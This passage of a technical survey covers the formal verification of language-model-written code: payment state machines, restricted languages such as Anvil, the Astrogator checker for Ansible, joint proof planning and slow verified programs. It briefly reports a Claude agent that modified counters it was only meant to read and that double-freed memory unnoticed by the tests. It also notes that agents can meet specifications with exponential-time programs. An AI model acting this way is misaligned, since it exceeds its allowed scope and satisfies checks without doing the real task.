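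*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) examines a real payment program that Claude models wrote as a state machine for Dubray's restaurant. A model checker explored the program together with a model of the card processor, Finix. The main paths were correct, but Dubray's audit found seven gaps in the handling of failures and cancellations. Nearly all arose because the program gave up on a payment that might still go through, without storing a record that would let it find the payment later. In the worst case, a member of staff cancels while the request to create the payment is still on its way. There is nothing to cancel yet, so the payment still reaches the card terminal, and the customer can pay for an order that the till shows as cancelled. The invariant above rules this out. After two rounds of repairs, the checked properties held with all five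 modelled types of failure enabled together.

Before the second round of repairs, Dubray also sent a duplicate request to Finix's own test system. The reply contained the existing payment's number in a different place from where the program looked for it, so the program's recovery code for duplicates could never run. The simulated processor that came with the program had the same mistake, so testing against it could not have revealed the problem.

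Payment companies also differ in their rules. *HoldSpec* (Sharma, 2026) models card holds, where the bank reserves money that the merchant takes later. A model checker verified eight safety and three liveness properties under six sets of rules, five of them from the documentation of the payment companies Stripe and Adyen, in a total of 4.4 seconds. If a merchant's account allows several partial withdrawals from one hold and the merchant has made one, Adyen lets the merchant cancel the rest, while Stripe refuses and expects a final withdrawal of zero. A proof that assumes one company's rules may therefore fail when the merchant changes provider.

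Sharma also generated tests from the model for use on a provider's real interface. These tests caught all 61 planted faults, while a hand-written set caught 69%. The perfect score was nearly guaranteed because a fault counted only if a search of the same model could expose it. Sharma had no access to a live provider, so did not test whether Stripe and Adyen follow their own documentation.

### Languages that leave things out

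One way to get checkable code from a model is to give it a language that allows nothing else. Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Vulcan*, did this for code that makes decisions inside larger systems, such as which item a cache should discard. They first let a Claude agent edit a cache simulator freely. In four of ten attempts it changed counters that it should only have read, and in one it freed the same memory twice, which the tests missed.

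The Anvil language has numbers, conditions and loops with fixed limits, but no pointers, arrays, memory allocation or recursion. Every Anvil program therefore stops and can't corrupt or leak memory, provided that any outside functions it calls are equally safe. People write those functions and check them once. The functions also store the history a decision needs, such as a running average, so the generated code doesn't have to store anything.

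On one task, deciding when to rent cheap but unreliable cloud machines, the Anvil program saved about 1.7 times as much money as the program from an unrestricted search with the same search budget, possibly because the model had less to explore. But a restriction can be too tight. When the model could only choose among eight items that a standard cache rule had preselected, its best program was barely better than the standard rule. Anvil also guarantees only that the program executes safely, so the quality of its decisions has to be tested in simulation.

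### A specification the user can read

A narrow language can also make the specification easier to write. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a checker for Ansible, a language for setting up servers. The user's request becomes a formal query that reads almost like English, such as "install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh". The user confirms the query, and a language model writes the Ansible code. Astrogator then runs both the query and the code symbolically and accepts the code if it makes every change the query requires. A knowledge base supplies technical details so the user doesn't need to know them, for example that Debian's numpy package is called python3-numpy.

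Six language models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks, and 334 were correct, judged mainly by tests. Astrogator accepted 277 of the correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). Of the programs it accepted, 79.8% were correct, compared with 26.5% of all programs.

Most of the wrong rejections happened because the knowledge base holds only one answer where several are right. For instance, zsh can be at /bin/zsh or /usr/bin/zsh. Of the 70 wrongly accepted programs, 49 came from a single task, which was to copy a file from one place to another on a server. These programs copied the file from the controlling computer instead. Astrogator allows code to rely on extra assumptions and lists them for the user to approve. Here the assumption was that the controlling computer had a file with the right contents, but the experiment skipped the approval step. Excluding this task,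 93% of the accepted programs were correct.

Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries themselves, so the rates measure the checker's performance. It is still unknown how often a user would confirm a wrong query.

### Planning the program and its proof together

In a general-purpose language, too, the form of a function affects its proof. Both functions below return the largest number in a non-empty list:

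```python
def largest_a(xs):
    if len(xs) == 1:
        return xs[0]
    return max(xs[0], largest_a(xs[1:]))

def largest_b(xs):
    m = xs[0]
    for x in xs[1:]:
        m = max(m, x)
    return m
```

The specification requires the result to be in the list and no element to be larger. Induction proves `largest_a` with the specification as it stands, because if the recursive call returns the largest element of the rest of the list, the function returns the largest of all. For `largest_b`, somebody also has to find a fact about `m` that holds partway through the loop. If a model writes `largest_b` first, this need becomes apparent only when the proof fails.

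Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, give a similar example in Lean. Their method has the model plan the program and the proof together before it writes either. The plan names the structure of the program, the invariant, and the lemmas the proof will use. If the proof later needs a lemma that the plan lacks, the model returns to planning instead of patching the code. With Claude Opus 4.7, the share of tasks solved was:

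| Benchmark | Program first, then proof | Planning the program only | Planning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina (189 tasks) | 68.3% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| AlgoVeri (77 tasks) | 40.3% | 44.8% | 48.1% |
| Lean4Commit0 (108 tasks) | 17.6% | 13.9% | 22.2% |

Li and colleagues ran each combination once, and the difference between 17.6% and 22.2% is only five tasks. But for the other three models, planning both halves beat the two main alternatives on every benchmark, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It also cost up to about 40% less on the hardest quarter of the tasks.

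Lean4Commit0 takes its tasks from real software libraries, and many of its properties link several functions. For example, looking up a setting must return the value that the program last stored. On these tasks, planning only the program did worse than not planning at all, probably because functions that are sensible individually can be awkward to connect in a proof.

### The cost in speed

The function that is easiest to prove correct may be impractical to run. In Python, `largest_a` exceeds the default recursion limit on a list of a few thousand numbers. Li and colleagues had to tell the models the expected algorithm or running time, because agents can otherwise satisfy a specification with a program that takes exponential time.

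Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) measured what happens without such an instruction in *AxDafny*. Their agent, which writes Dafny programs with proofs for contest problems, produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty problems. When they compiled these programs to Python and ran the original contest tests, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. Of 75 verified programs for easy problems, 32 passed. None of the failures was a wrong answer.

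Breen and colleagues give two causes for the slowness. The specifications don't limit running time, so the agent can choose whatever implementation is easiest to prove. Dafny's sets and maps are also slow once compiled to Python. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, so part of the slowness may have nothing to do with verification.

The payment log has the same weakness. `record` searches the whole log on every call, which adds up to about 500 billion comparisons over a million payments. A separate set of keys would make each search almost instant but would require one more invariant, that the set contains exactly the keys in the log. The programmer can keep the slow version as the specification and prove that the fast one gives the same results.

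With enough work, verified code can be fast. Amazon Web Services spent four years building a new version of its authorization engine in Dafny that behaves like the old one. The engine handles a billion calls per second, according to *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization*.

### Can a classification predict what is provable?

Skomarovsky, in *Your AI Just Wrote 500 Lines of Code*, rates code by five factors: purity, size of the state space, clarity of the specification, number of outside dependencies, and concurrency. The ratings place each piece of code in one of four tiers, from "directly verifiable" to "intractable". The checklist is useful, and the payment service can be divided in a similar way.

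The factors that Skomarovsky calls independent affect one another. A call to a bank, for example, makes code impure and also adds a dependency. A finite state space makes every temporal-logic question about the code decidable, so it also affects the rating for the specification. Skomarovsky even reports that pure code with well-structured state has no concurrency problem, though this is true only if the code is also pure internally. The threads of a softmax kernel can race even though the kernel computes a pure function of its inputs.

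The same assumption distorts the article's confidence estimate. Skomarovsky takes ten dependencies that are each 95% likely to behave as assumed and multiplies the probabilities to get 60% confidence that all ten will. This is right only if the dependencies fail independently. Without independence, the figure can be anything from 50% to 95%.

A function can be pure and sequential, with no stored state or dependencies, and still be hard to verify. For example, proving that a function testing whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ never returns true for positive integers with n > 2 means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Loops were about as hard as concurrency in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), in which older language models wrote specifications for a program verifier. Overall, 31.4% of the resulting functions verified, compared with 12.3% of concurrent functions and 11.4%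 of functions with loops.

Skomarovsky also warns that two verified components don't automatically make a verified system, because their dependencies add up. This is correct, but the $3.20 error in the payment service happens because no specification covers the link between `fee` and `record`, and it involves no extra dependency.

The last tier, labeled "mathematically impossible", is the weakest part of Skomarovsky's classification. It covers code with an undecidable specification, and code that combines unbounded state, concurrency and opaque dependencies. But a program in an undecidable class can still have a short proof. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts its input, yet Skomarovsky rightly puts sorting functions in the easiest tier.

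Some properties of the payment service can be proved, although Skomarovsky's rule puts the service beyond proof because it has an unbounded log, handles many payments at once and depends on a bank whose code nobody at the company can read. The invariant that links the service's parts follows from the three assumptions about the bank, and the log's total equals the sum of its entries whatever the bank replies. Code in the last tier may still be provable, but the proof will probably take a lot of work or rest on many assumptions.
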